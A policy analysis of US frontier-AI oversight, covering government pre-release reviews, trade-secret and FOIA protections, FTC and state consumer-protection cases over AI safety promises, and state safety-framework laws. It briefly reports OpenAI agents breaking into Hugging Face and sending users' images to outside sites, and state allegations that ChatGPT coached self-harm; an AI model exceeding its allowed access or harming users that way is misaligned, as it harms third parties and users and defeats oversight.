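Adam Conner works on technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank. In the center's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, he argues that the administration has created a licensing system in all but name.

On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, forcing the company to withdraw them from public use. Americans lost access too, presumably because a company can't keep every foreigner out of a service that anyone can join. The shutdown lasted 19 days, according to *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026). On 26 June OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners instead of the public, saying the government had asked it to. Sam Altman called this "bad news". The administration cleared a broad launch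 in early July.

Conner accepts that none of these steps alone is a licence, but argues that OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic and so could hardly treat the government's request as an ordinary favour. People with different politics agree with him. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) described the order as creating "de facto involuntary licensing", and Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute also called it a de facto licensing regime.

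Two leading developers could not release a model when they wanted to, but it is less clear that the framework was the cause. Both episodes came before officials had finished it, and the export controls followed fears about what Anthropic's models could do, not a refusal to take part in a review. Conner himself says the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. A clearer test would come if a company declined a review and released a covered model anyway. If officials took no action against the company, the framework would be voluntary in practice. Until that happens, a company deciding whether to share has to allow for the possibility that refusing will harm it.

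### Four things a company can share

A bakery can let an inspector taste its bread without handing over the recipe. AI developers have similar choices.

The most limited form of access is query access, in which officials send questions to a model that stays on the company's computers. They can learn what the model can do without being able to copy it directly, but somebody with enough of its answers could train an imitation. Query access also puts the government's secrets at risk, because the company could log the questions. If the NSA's benchmarks are classified, officials may want to run the model on computers the company can't see.

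A company can also share the results of its own tests. These help officials decide what to examine, but they list the model's known weaknesses and when the company learned of each one.

Training details, such as data sources and the methods that worked, matter most to rivals, who could use a good idea without stealing a file. Anthropic redacted parts of an assessment by METR in November 2026, saying they could speed up other developers. The Congressional Research Service expects companies that join the framework to face more probing questions about architecture, training data and red-teaming.

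Giving officials the model's weights lets them test it most freely, since they can run it without the company's filters and retrain it to find abilities that its safeguards hide. But anyone who stole the weights could do the same, and the company could not recall the stolen copy.

Even when officials don't need a model's weights, a company may have to spend a lot of its experts' time on negotiations. Leicht writes in *Locked Down* that before officials accepted the release of Fable 5, Anthropic had to demonstrate the classifiers, or automatic filters, that made the model refuse dangerous requests. He describes "agonising rounds of negotiation".

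### What could go wrong for the company

Companies' obvious fear is a leak. The Congressional Research Service warns that concentrating sensitive details about models in federal systems could attract attackers. The NSA has lost secrets before. In 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools widely attributed to the agency, and within weeks criminals had used one of them in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted British hospitals. Developers have security failures too, but a company that shares its weights has to worry about the government's defences as well as its own.

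Some trusted partners may be rivals of the company sharing its model. Microsoft and Google are natural candidates for early access because much of the economy depends on their computing services, but both also build frontier models. The law firm Ropes & Gray warned clients that the choice of partners could have significant competitive effects. De Mooy puts the number of organisations with early access at roughly 100 and notes that the government has published no criteria for choosing them.

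Companies also hesitate because sharing a model before release could delay its launch. A May draft of the order allowed the government 90 days, while some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* reports that industry representatives argued the longer period would slow product releases. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) advised developers to consider allowing for even the shorter period in their release schedules.

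The delay costs a company more when the model it submits is nearly finished, because the company could otherwise be selling it. Axios also reported that "employees would be limited from accessing models" during the review. Nolan takes "employees" to mean the developer's own staff, who might otherwise use the model to write code or build its successor.

Finally, what a company shares may reach a journalist through a public-records request or a plaintiff through a lawsuit. Several laws limit these risks, but each leaves a gap.

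### What the law protects

The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose a company's trade secrets without legal authority. Offenders lose their jobs and face up to a year in prison. But only prosecutors can enforce the act. In *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979), the Supreme Court held that a company can't sue under it, although the company can ask a court to review an agency's decision to release its information. The act doesn't generally cover employees of a trusted partner, so a developer needs a contract with each partner.

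The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request federal records, but its Exemption 4 allows agencies to withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial information obtained from a person or company. For decades, many courts required proof that disclosure would probably cause substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court dropped that requirement in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). Information now counts as confidential at least when its owner customarily keeps it private and the government received it under an assurance of privacy.

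That helps AI developers, but the court did not decide what happens if the government gave no assurance, so a company should get one in writing before it shares anything. Exemption 4 may also not cover what officials discover themselves, because an agency doesn't obtain its own findings from a company. If CAISI found that a model could break into a bank, its report might need a different exemption, such as the one for classified information. Also, no exemption allows an agency to withhold records from Congress.

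*Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984) shows that the legal protection of trade secrets shared with the government depends on the terms under which a company shares them. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) test data to get its pesticides approved. The Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property, so the government may owe compensation if it discloses them after promising not to. This protection applied to data Monsanto submitted between 1972 and 1978, when the law guaranteed confidentiality, but not to later data, because by then the law gave companies notice of how the EPA could use and disclose their submissions.

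A developer that accepted a framework allowing officials to show its model to trusted partners would struggle to claim compensation for the disclosure. Even if it won, the money would arrive after rivals had learned its secret.

None of these laws stops a court from ordering a company to produce its own copy of a test result, and the Federal Trade Commission can also demand documents. Test results can therefore be used as evidence against a company even if it never shares them, though sharing creates more copies and a record of who knew about a danger.

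### When sharing pays

A company that considers only its own interests gains from sharing when

F + M > D + K + E

Here F is the expected saving from government testers finding flaws before release, M is any extra business from passing a review, D is the cost of delay, K is the expected cost of a leak, and E is the expected cost of the shared material being used against the company.

For the company with annual revenue of $50 billion that would lose 5% of its sales while a release waits, a 30-day delay costs about $205 million. Suppose there is a 1% chance of a leak that would cost $10 billion, so K is $100 million, and a 5% chance that the material leads to a $1 billion judgment, so E is $50 million. If officials have a 10% chance of finding a flaw that would have cost the company $2 billion, F is $200 million. With no market benefit, sharing leaves the company $155 million worse off. The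 table shows the effect of changing one term at a time.

| Change | Expected result of sharing |
|---|---|
| None | $155 million loss |
| Nobody can use the material as evidence | $105 million loss |
| The review lasts 14 days | $46 million loss |
| Passing the review brings $250 million in extra sales | $95 million gain |

Liability protection and a 14-day review would together produce a gain of about $4 million, though neither is enough by itself. The 90-day review in the May draft would have cost $616 million in delay alone.

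These figures are invented, and K is the hardest to estimate because a theft of frontier weights could cost far more than $10 billion. F also leaves out harm to people who could never make the company pay. A review could therefore be worthwhile for the public even when a company would rationally decline it.

A federal review could plausibly help developers sell their models. Dion Hinchcliffe, an analyst at the Futurum Group, told CIO Dive that even a voluntary review could speed up purchases from developers that test carefully. But customers who can't read the review framework don't know what passing it means, so the secrecy that protects developers may also reduce this benefit.

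The formula can also include Conner's argument. If refusing a review carried a 20% chance of losing half the company's sales for 19 days, avoiding that risk would be worth about $260 million. The company would then gain financially by sharing, even if the government did not improve its terms.

### When silence is bad news

Customers might reasonably suspect a company that refuses to share its models. In separate 1981 papers, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom explained when that suspicion is justified.

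Suppose every company has a safety score between 0 and 100, with all scores equally likely, and customers pay more for a higher one. If nobody publishes, customers assume that each company has the average score, 50. Every company above 50 then gains by publishing. Once they do, customers assume that a silent company scores 25, so companies above 25 publish too. This continues until only a company with a score of 0 has no reason to publish, and customers correctly assume that a silent company scores 0.

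The argument assumes that a company loses nothing by publishing. Suppose it loses the equivalent of 15 points. If every company scoring below some t stays silent, customers assume that a silent company scores t/2. A company scoring t gets t − 15 by publishing and t/2 by staying silent, which are equal when t is 30. Companies below 30 therefore stay silent, and customers can't tell a company scoring 29 from one scoring 2. If the loss is 50 points or more, nobody publishes, and customers learn nothing from silence.

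Customers also need to know that a company has a result to publish. Suppose 50 of 100 companies have never run the test and would average 50 if they did. Of the other 50, about 21 have low scores, averaging about 21, and keep them private. The average for all the silent companies is then about 41, so a company that scored below that does better by staying silent, because customers can't tell it apart from those that never tested.

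The argument also fails if customers can't verify the score, because every company could then claim 100. AI test results are hard to verify. A model that fails to hack a network in a test may lack the skill, or the tester may have given up after an hour.

Officials running the June 2026 framework know which companies they invited and which declined, so they can draw some conclusions from a refusal, but the public usually can't. Ropes & Gray points out that a developer may not even know in advance whether its model meets the classified threshold. A developer's silence could mean that its model falls below the threshold, that officials never briefed the company, or that the company has something to hide. De Mooy wants the government to publish yearly figures on how many models it reviewed, how long the reviews took and what it decided. Naming the developers that submitted models would make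 silence even more informative, without revealing anything about how the models work.

### Protected reporting in other fields

Congress has tried to encourage companies to share security information by limiting what others can do with it. Under a 2002 law, the Department of Homeland Security accepts "protected critical infrastructure information" from companies such as power and water suppliers. Agencies can't release this information under public-records laws. If the company submitted it in good faith, nobody can use it directly in a civil case without the company's consent. An official who knowingly leaks it can go to prison.

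The protection covers only what the company submits, so a regulator or plaintiff who obtains the same facts independently can use them. This limit is sensible, since otherwise a company could suppress an embarrassing record by sending it to the government. But the law applies only to information about the security of critical infrastructure. A report that a model can hack into power stations might qualify, while a report that it deceives its testers probably wouldn't.

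The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 covers technical signs of an attack, such as a malicious program's digital fingerprint, and measures for defending against one. It protects companies from lawsuits over sharing this information in the approved way, exempts the information from public-records laws, and limits how regulators can use it. Companies also get some antitrust protection when they share with one another. An AI company could use the act to report how an attacker had misused its model, but the act doesn't obviously cover an unreleased model's weights or training methods.

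The 2015 act also shows that such protection can lapse. Congress let it expire on 1 October 2025, revived it that November and later extended it to 30 September 2026. In June, Ropes & Gray listed the act as a possible protection for companies that join the order's clearinghouse for software flaws. A company relying on it for anything shared after September has to check that Congress has renewed it again.

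Aviation has gone furthest in separating the people who learn about a mistake from the people who punish it. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a ridge in Virginia while approaching Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United crew had narrowly avoided the same mistake. United warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA's. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA took over collecting the reports the following year.

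NASA removes names before sharing what it learns from safety reports. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation to NASA within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, even if the FAA finds out some other way. The protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes.

An AI version would need a similar recipient with no power to punish. CAISI is closer to this than the NSA or the White House task force, though it belongs to the same administration. In October, the task force told developers to report incidents and warned that a "failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). That warning may frighten a company into reporting incidents that others would discover anyway, but it gives the company little reason to volunteer incidents that would otherwise stay hidden.

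It would also be much harder to keep a company anonymous than a pilot, because thousands of pilots might have made a given mistake, while only a few companies could have built a model that broke into a government website.

### The price of secrecy

Protections for companies can leave the public uninformed. The policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation said of the framework, "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work." Lori Trahan, a member of Congress who co-sponsored a bill on frontier AI, wants this work done by a civilian agency, where the public can question it. According to De Mooy, within days of the June order the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments. If so, customers might never learn that officials had found a company exaggerating its safety tests.

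Immunity from liability can also weaken other promises. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which reviews a frontier developer's policy proposals, argues that liability for severe harm, with no blanket safe harbour, would give the other obligations consequences. If companies could escape liability by showing officials a dangerous model, they would have a reason to share it but would be under less pressure to fix it.

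This is a good argument against protecting the company's conduct, but a much weaker one against protecting the copy the company submits. A rule could stop plaintiffs from using that copy while still letting them demand the original test records and sue over a decision to release the model. In the illustrative calculation, this narrower protection would reduce E, but not to zero. The company would have to accept the remaining risk because that risk makes it careful.

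Openness about procedure could also help both sides. De Mooy accepts that some technical details should stay classified, but wants public thresholds, a fixed time limit, written reasons and a right of appeal. She would also let a company release its model when the time runs out unless officials invoke a specific legal power. The public could then see who had stopped a release and why, and a developer could put a firm upper limit on D.

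Another option is to make disclosure mandatory. Americans for Responsible Innovation has proposed requiring developers to disclose how they use AI to build new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). With a legal duty, the government would not have to guess what a company's silence on that subject means, though companies would still need protection against leaks.

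Signatories to the 2026 accord promise to hire an external auditor, which gives them a way to share less with government. An auditor can examine weights and training records on the company's premises and give officials only its conclusions, so the government never has to store the model. Alder, the imaginary signatory with the thorough audit, could send its report to CAISI under a written assurance of confidentiality. Exemption 4 would be more likely to cover that report than one written by CAISI, because it would come from a company. But the accord doesn't require signatories to show officials the audit, and Alder's lawyers might advise against it because the report would list three models released without a required test. Birch wouldn't face that risk in sharing its report, because its consultancy never looked at any test records.

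## Using consumer protection law against a broken safety promise

Few laws require AI developers to have outsiders audit their safety controls. But a developer that tells customers about an audit that never happened has misled them, and Section 5 of the US Federal Trade Commission Act has prohibited "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce since 1938. The prohibition covers AI models as it does other products.

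### The tests for deception and unfairness

The FTC set out its test for deception in a 1983 policy statement that courts have widely followed. A representation, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who are acting reasonably and is material, which means likely to affect what they buy or how they use it. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone or that anyone lost money.

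A company also needs a reasonable basis for an objective claim before making it, as Brinsa (2026) explains in *AI Safety Promises Are Becoming Federal Evidence*. A developer that advertises, without checking, that its agents can't reach the internet fails this requirement even if the claim turns out to be true.

Unfairness has a separate test, which Congress wrote into the statute in 1994. The conduct must seriously harm consumers, or be likely to, in a way they had no reasonable means of avoiding. Any good the conduct does for consumers or for competition must also not exceed the harm. Brinsa notes that speculative harm doesn't count, though a significant risk of concrete harm can.

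A deception claim depends on what a company said or left out, but the FTC can bring an unfairness claim even if the company promised nothing. When a company breaks a promise, deception is usually easier to establish because the FTC can compare the company's statement with the facts and doesn't have to weigh an injury against the product's benefits.

### An audit that never took place

Suppose Cedar, a third imaginary developer, sells a model to hospitals. Its sales page reads, "An independent auditor checks our safety controls every year." Cedar has talked to two audit firms but hired neither. A hospital picks Cedar over a cheaper rival.

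The sentence on the sales page is an express representation. It makes no difference whether the employee who wrote it believed that an audit was under way.

The claim is also likely to mislead. "Checks" is in the present tense, so a reasonable buyer would think somebody had already examined the controls. The FTC judges a claim from the standpoint of its intended audience, so Cedar might argue that a hospital's purchasing staff should have asked for the auditor's report. That defence is weak because buyers can generally rely on a plain factual statement. A correction on another page of the website would probably not help Cedar either.

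Cedar has most reason to contest the element of materiality. The FTC presumes that express claims are material, since a company rarely pays to advertise something its customers don't care about. Cedar could rebut this presumption by showing that hospitals chose it for its accuracy and ignored the audit. That argument would fail if the hospital asked bidders in its tender whether they had been audited.

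Cedar's controls might be excellent, but this is no defence, because the hospital paid for a model that somebody independent had checked.

An unfairness case would need more facts. Suppose the model leaks 40,000 patients' records through a flaw that a competent audit would have found. The patients suffered a substantial injury they could not have avoided, and skipping the audit had no benefit except that it saved perhaps $2 million. The FTC could bring the case even if Cedar's sales page had never mentioned auditors. Without the leak, the FTC would struggle to show a substantial injury.

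### Weaker versions of the promise

Now suppose Cedar made its promise only in a letter to the White House, and officials filed the letter away. No customer saw the promise, so it didn't mislead any of them. Knowingly lying to federal officials about an audit can be a crime, but Cedar didn't lie if it meant to keep the promise when it made it.

If the White House publishes the letter and Cedar links to it from the sales page, the FTC has nearly the same case as before. The outcome is less certain if newspapers report the letter but Cedar never mentions it to customers. Cedar would argue that it was discussing policy with the government, not advertising, and that hospitals don't choose suppliers by reading presidential documents. Zweifel-Keegan argues in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* that the FTC can enforce commitments like those in the 2026 accord, much as Davis Wright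 Tremaine predicted for the 2023 text. Both views are forecasts rather than rulings. Anyone hoping to prove them right should look for places where a signatory repeated its pledge to buyers.

Whether a promise about the future is false or misleading can depend on what the company intends while the promise is on its page. The statement "We will hire an independent auditor by 31 December" is false in November if emails show that Cedar's managers have already decided not to hire one, but not merely because Cedar hasn't hired one yet. If the managers decide in February to abandon a promised yearly audit but leave the promise on the page, it misleads every customer who reads it from then on.

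The FTC has acted on promises of this kind. Toysmart, an online toy shop, promised customers it would never share their information with a third party. When it failed in 2000 and put its customer list up for sale, the FTC sued, and Toysmart eventually destroyed the list.

But Cedar could also drop its promise openly. New customers would then know that the promise no longer applied, and only those who had bought in reliance on the old wording would have much to complain about. When Anthropic removed the commitment to pause from its safety framework, it announced the change and gave reasons, so it is hard to imagine a deception case on behalf of later customers. Consumer protection law can discourage a company from pretending to keep a promise, but it is much less useful for making the company keep it.

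Finally, the promise might be too vague to test. "We take safety seriously" is what lawyers call puffery, a boast that no reasonable buyer treats as a fact. Many statements fall between that and Cedar's original sentence. Brinsa points to words such as "sandboxed", "isolated" and "monitored", which can be harmless description in one setting and a testable claim in a sales presentation.

Consumer protection law gives companies a reason to keep their safety promises vague, because the FTC can compare a developer's conduct with exact commitments but not with slogans. The best remedy is probably for large customers to refuse to buy until a developer answers their safety questions specifically and in writing.

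### The precedent of privacy promises

When American companies first posted privacy policies on their websites, no general federal law required them to. But from the late 1990s, the FTC treated breaking those policies as deception.

One of the promises in the FTC's case against Facebook was much like Cedar's. Facebook charged developers up to $375 for a "Verified Apps" badge and told users that it had checked the security of apps with the badge. According to the FTC's 2011 complaint, Facebook had checked them no more than any other app. The company settled without paying anything. The resulting order, final in 2012, banned it from misrepresenting its privacy practices and required outside assessments every two years for 20 years. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion, about 9% of its 2018 revenue, for violating that order.

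TRUSTe, a kind of auditor, sold privacy seals to websites and told the public that it rechecked every seal holder annually. The FTC found that it had skipped more than 1,000 of these checks between 2006 and 2013. TRUSTe settled in 2014 for $200,000, or less than $200 for each missed check.

These cases establish that a promise can be enforceable even though no law required anyone to make it. They are less encouraging about how quickly penalties come and how large they are. Facebook paid nothing for misleading users about the badge, and it paid the $5 billion eight years after the complaint, for violating an order.

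### What a first offence costs

Under the FTC Act, the FTC generally can't get a civil penalty for a first violation of Section 5. It can get one if a company breaks an existing order or certain rules, or knowingly does something that the FTC has formally warned is illegal. The penalty is just over $53,000 per violation at the 2025 rate.

Refunds have also become harder to get. For decades the FTC asked courts directly to make companies return customers' money. But in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court held unanimously that the provision the FTC had relied on allows injunctions but not refunds. Unless the company broke an FTC rule, the agency now usually has to win an administrative case first, then persuade a court that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. Cedar's claim might well meet that standard, but the process could take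 years.

So the most likely result of a first case against Cedar is an order to stop making the claim, perhaps with 20 years of reporting duties. In the deterrence formula, the legal sanction S is close to zero, but the loss of reputation R might not be, since hospitals would read about the complaint.

But if Cedar made another false claim to 2,000 customers while under an order, and a court counted each customer as a separate violation, the maximum penalty would be about $106 million. That is more than the $96 million the company in the earlier example stood to gain by skipping two weeks of tests, though a judge could set a much lower penalty.

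### Rytr, and who decides which cases to bring

Rytr sold an AI writing tool whose features included drafting customer reviews. In September 2024 the FTC, then under Lina Khan, accused it of giving users the means to deceive shoppers, and Rytr agreed to stop selling the feature. Andrew Ferguson, then an ordinary commissioner, dissented, and Melissa Holyoak joined him. Zweifel-Keegan summarises the dissent as arguing that unfairness requires proof of a substantial injury that people can't avoid, and that punishing a developer because other people might misuse a general-purpose tool would stretch the agency's authority and discourage innovation.

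Ferguson later became chairman, and at the end of 2025 the commission vacated the order. It had lasted about a year.

The dissent is a limited obstacle to enforcing safety promises, because the FTC's complaint was about what Rytr's customers might do with the product, not about anything false that Rytr had told them. On the day it announced that case, the FTC also announced one against DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer" without testing whether it performed as well as a human lawyer. Ferguson voted for that case, and DoNotPay paid $193,000. A commissioner can consistently hold that developers aren't responsible for every misuse of a tool but must tell the truth about it.

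Rytr is more worrying as an example of how quickly an order can disappear when the FTC's leadership changes. The president chooses the FTC's chairman, and in March 2025 President Trump removed its two Democratic commissioners. The FTC (2026) told a Senate committee that it is often "the tip of the spear" for the administration's priorities. There is a case for letting an elected president set an agency's priorities, but it means that a company can't predict from the statute alone whether anyone will act on a broken promise, and the company may be tempted to rely on political connections instead.

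### The investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic

On 30 September 2026, the day after the companies signed the accord, the FTC confirmed that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers over risks to consumers. It had opened the investigation that summer, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. Brinsa reports that, according to officials, the investigation began before OpenAI disclosed in July that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. So neither the disclosure nor the accord can have prompted it.

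Two weeks later, on 14 October, the FTC sent both companies civil investigative demands, which are subpoenas it can issue before deciding whether to sue. Each is more than 50 pages long and covers marketing materials as well as documents on security incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). An investigator could use these to compare what a company told its customers with what it knew. The FTC is using its ordinary authority over unfair or deceptive practices. An FTC spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*).

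On 26 October, while Anthropic was pitching its shares to investors, the FTC demanded testimony from its executives. Anthropic had warned those investors that the investigation could bring significant costs and force it to change the design of its models. It had also said that it expected disproportionate scrutiny from the government. Curi (2026), in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, thought the demand appeared to confirm this. This is weak evidence, though, because the FTC said that individuals at other AI companies had also received demands. By early December, the agency had announced no complaint against either company.

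The FTC may never announce a complaint. In 2023 it sent OpenAI a similar demand, which sought the company's advertisements, public statements about risk and any research on what consumers understood, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC investigates possible ChatGPT harms*. The FTC had not followed that demand with a public complaint when the new investigation began three years later.

Consumer protection law suits some of the incidents better than others. In September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had sent data to outside websites, including 53 images that ChatGPT users had uploaded. All the images came from users who had not opted out of letting OpenAI train on their data. To show deception, the FTC would need a statement by OpenAI that those users would reasonably have taken to mean that their images would not be sent to outside websites. To show unfairness, it would have to establish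 how badly the exposure hurt them.

A deception claim fits the break-in at Hugging Face poorly, because the harm did not depend on anyone believing what OpenAI had said. But the FTC could still consider an unfairness claim, which would not require it to prove intent. That could matter because the main federal law against hacking requires a person to gain access intentionally. Zweifel-Keegan describes testimony by Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, that hacking laws are poorly equipped to deal with AI agents.

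Ferguson is impatient with companies that talk about agents as if they were people. "I don't think we would say, 'Oh, what do we do about the tool?'" he told a Reuters event in September, adding that "audit trails tell the real story". Zweifel-Keegan concludes that companies will in effect need logs of who authorised an agent's task and with what limits. That is sensible advice, but the chairman's remarks aren't a rule, and the next chairman might disagree with them.

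### State attorneys general

Every state has its own law against deceptive business practices, and many copy the wording of Section 5. These laws often allow penalties for a first violation, and *AMG Capital* doesn't limit what state courts can order under them. The president also can't dismiss a state attorney general.

On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. It also sued Sam Altman personally and asked for up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). One of its allegations comes close to a broken safety promise. Florida alleges that OpenAI spent one week evaluating GPT-4o and that Altman personally overruled safety staff who wanted longer, as Fox Business' *5 most explosive claims from Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman* reports. If true, this would help a deception case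 only when combined with something OpenAI told the public about its testing. Later that month, a coalition of attorneys general was also investigating OpenAI, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026).

On 14 October eight more states sued: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They coordinated, but each filed in its own courts, so the judges could reach different answers under different state laws.

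Several of the claims would stand even if OpenAI had never said anything about safety. The states allege that ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice, reinforced delusions, and coached people to harm themselves or others. Arkansas also alleges that OpenAI collected children's data without proper age checks. Iowa accuses the company of failing to provide proper warnings or restrictions, especially for minors (Opsahl, 2026, *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT*). Nebraska's suit relies partly on a law about designing online services for children (KVSH, 2026, *Hilgers Files Suit Against ChatGPT*). The states also object to OpenAI's agents hacking other companies.

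The remaining claims depend on OpenAI's own statements. Arkansas alleges that the company told users ChatGPT was safe and sold it as suitable for teenagers while knowing of serious risks (Stan, *Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety*, 2026). The states also say that OpenAI misled people into thinking ChatGPT undergoes adequate safety testing (Fortune, *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'*, 2026).

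These claims are the most relevant to voluntary commitments, but they are harder to prove than the one against Cedar because "safe" and "adequate" are matters of degree. OpenAI can say that no reasonable adult takes "safe" to mean that a chatbot never gives bad advice, and it can point to its own warnings. Altman recently told Politico that "the world should accept some bad things happening" in return for the technology's benefits. Iowa's attorney general quoted this against the company, but it is also an unusually frank disclosure of risk. The states will have a stronger case if they can find a specific statement, such as a description of a test, and records showing that OpenAI did not do what it described.

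OpenAI replied that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that "no system can be perfect". It said it wanted to work with states on industry-wide policies, "not just one company", according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). On rogue agents, it said it was reviewing its misaligned models and had found nothing close to the July incident. Fortune notes that all the allegations may predate August, when OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers. That timing might help the company resist an order to change its product, but it wouldn't undo a misleading statement from the spring.

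None of these replies directly addresses whether OpenAI described its testing accurately. A short press statement on the day of a lawsuit is poorly suited to that, and the company will have to answer in court.

The penalties could be large. Arkansas is seeking $10,000 per violation, and another $10,000 for each one that hurt an older or disabled person. At the basic rate, a court would have to find 9,600 violations to cancel out a $96 million gain, which is plausible if every misled user counts as one. In August Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement that resolved claims by nearly every state over teenagers' use of social media. That case was more about harm to children than broken pledges, but it shows that states acting together can impose costs large enough to matter to a large company.

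Arkansas also wants the court to stop OpenAI from testing its most advanced models until outside monitors confirm that its safeguards work. This demand is stricter than anything in the accord. A judge may well be reluctant to let one state halt a San Francisco company's research, and might prefer to order the company to correct its advertising.

Texas and California have also sued, bringing the total to at least eleven states. California's suit, filed in November, accuses OpenAI of deceptive safety claims and of being a public nuisance, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026). The suit also makes the campaign look less partisan, since seven of the eight attorneys general who sued in October were Republicans. But state attorneys general are mostly elected, and many hope for higher office, which gives them a reason to sue a famous company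 rather than a more careless but little-known one.

### How Birch could keep the accord and still deceive

Consumer protection law could hold a company to more than the accord's auditor promise requires. Birch, the imaginary signatory, has hired a consultancy that only confirms that Birch's written safety policies exist. Suppose Birch's sales page reads, "An external auditor examines our safety controls." Birch has kept its promise under the accord. But a reasonable customer would probably think somebody had checked whether the controls work, and Birch hasn't disclosed that the consultancy never sees a test record. An omission like that can make a statement deceptive even if it is literally true.

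Birch could avoid the problem by describing the work accurately, but then the audit wouldn't impress anyone. It could also say nothing to customers, which would leave the FTC with little to act on.

An auditor's files can become evidence too. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reports that the FTC's investigation also covers METR, an evaluator. If officials can request an evaluator's records, they can presumably request those of an auditor under the accord, even one that reports only to a company's directors.

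That creates a risk for Alder, whose thorough auditor found three models released without a required test. If Alder's sales page claims that the company completes every required test before release, the audit report would prove the claim false. A company's lawyers might wrongly conclude that it should get a shallower audit. Alder would do better to correct the sales page as soon as the report arrives, because the longer it leaves the claim up after reading the report, the easier it becomes to show that it knew the claim was false.

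## Laws and agreements that make a published safety policy binding

A law can require an AI company to publish its own safety framework and penalise the company for departing from it or lying about it. Each company chooses its own tests, so legislators don't need to know which ones suit a frontier model. California, New York and Illinois have enacted such laws since September 2025.

Suppose a town requires every swimming pool operator to post a lifeguard plan and fines any operator who doesn't follow their own plan. An operator who promised two lifeguards and supplied one would owe a fine, but one who promised "appropriate supervision" could put one teenager in charge and claim to have complied.

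### Three laws from one template

California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), came first. Legislators wrote in its findings that the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them reported enough to protect the public. The act makes the central promise of the Seoul pledge compulsory for the largest developers, whether or not they signed the pledge.

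Under the act, a frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, the same threshold as in President Biden's order. A "large frontier developer" also had, together with its affiliates, revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Large developers must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they set danger thresholds, reduce risks, use outside assessors, protect unreleased weights and manage models that only their own staff use.

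The framework need only cover catastrophic risk. The act defines this as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping its developer's or user's control. A promise about bias or teenagers' safety probably doesn't become binding just because a company puts it in the same document.

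New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) copy most of California's wording.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but framework and audit duties start on 1 January 2028 |
| Who has the full duties | Developers above 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | Same, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Same as California |
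| What they must publish | A safety framework, and a report with each new or substantially modified model | Same, but the framework must go into detail | Same as California, plus a summary and redacted copy of each audit |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
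| Outside audit | Not required | Not required | Every year |
| Maximum penalty for breaking the main duties | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Who may sue for the penalty | Attorney general only | Attorney general only | Attorney general only |

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's original RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment cut the act's maximum fines by 90%. They had been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for each later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

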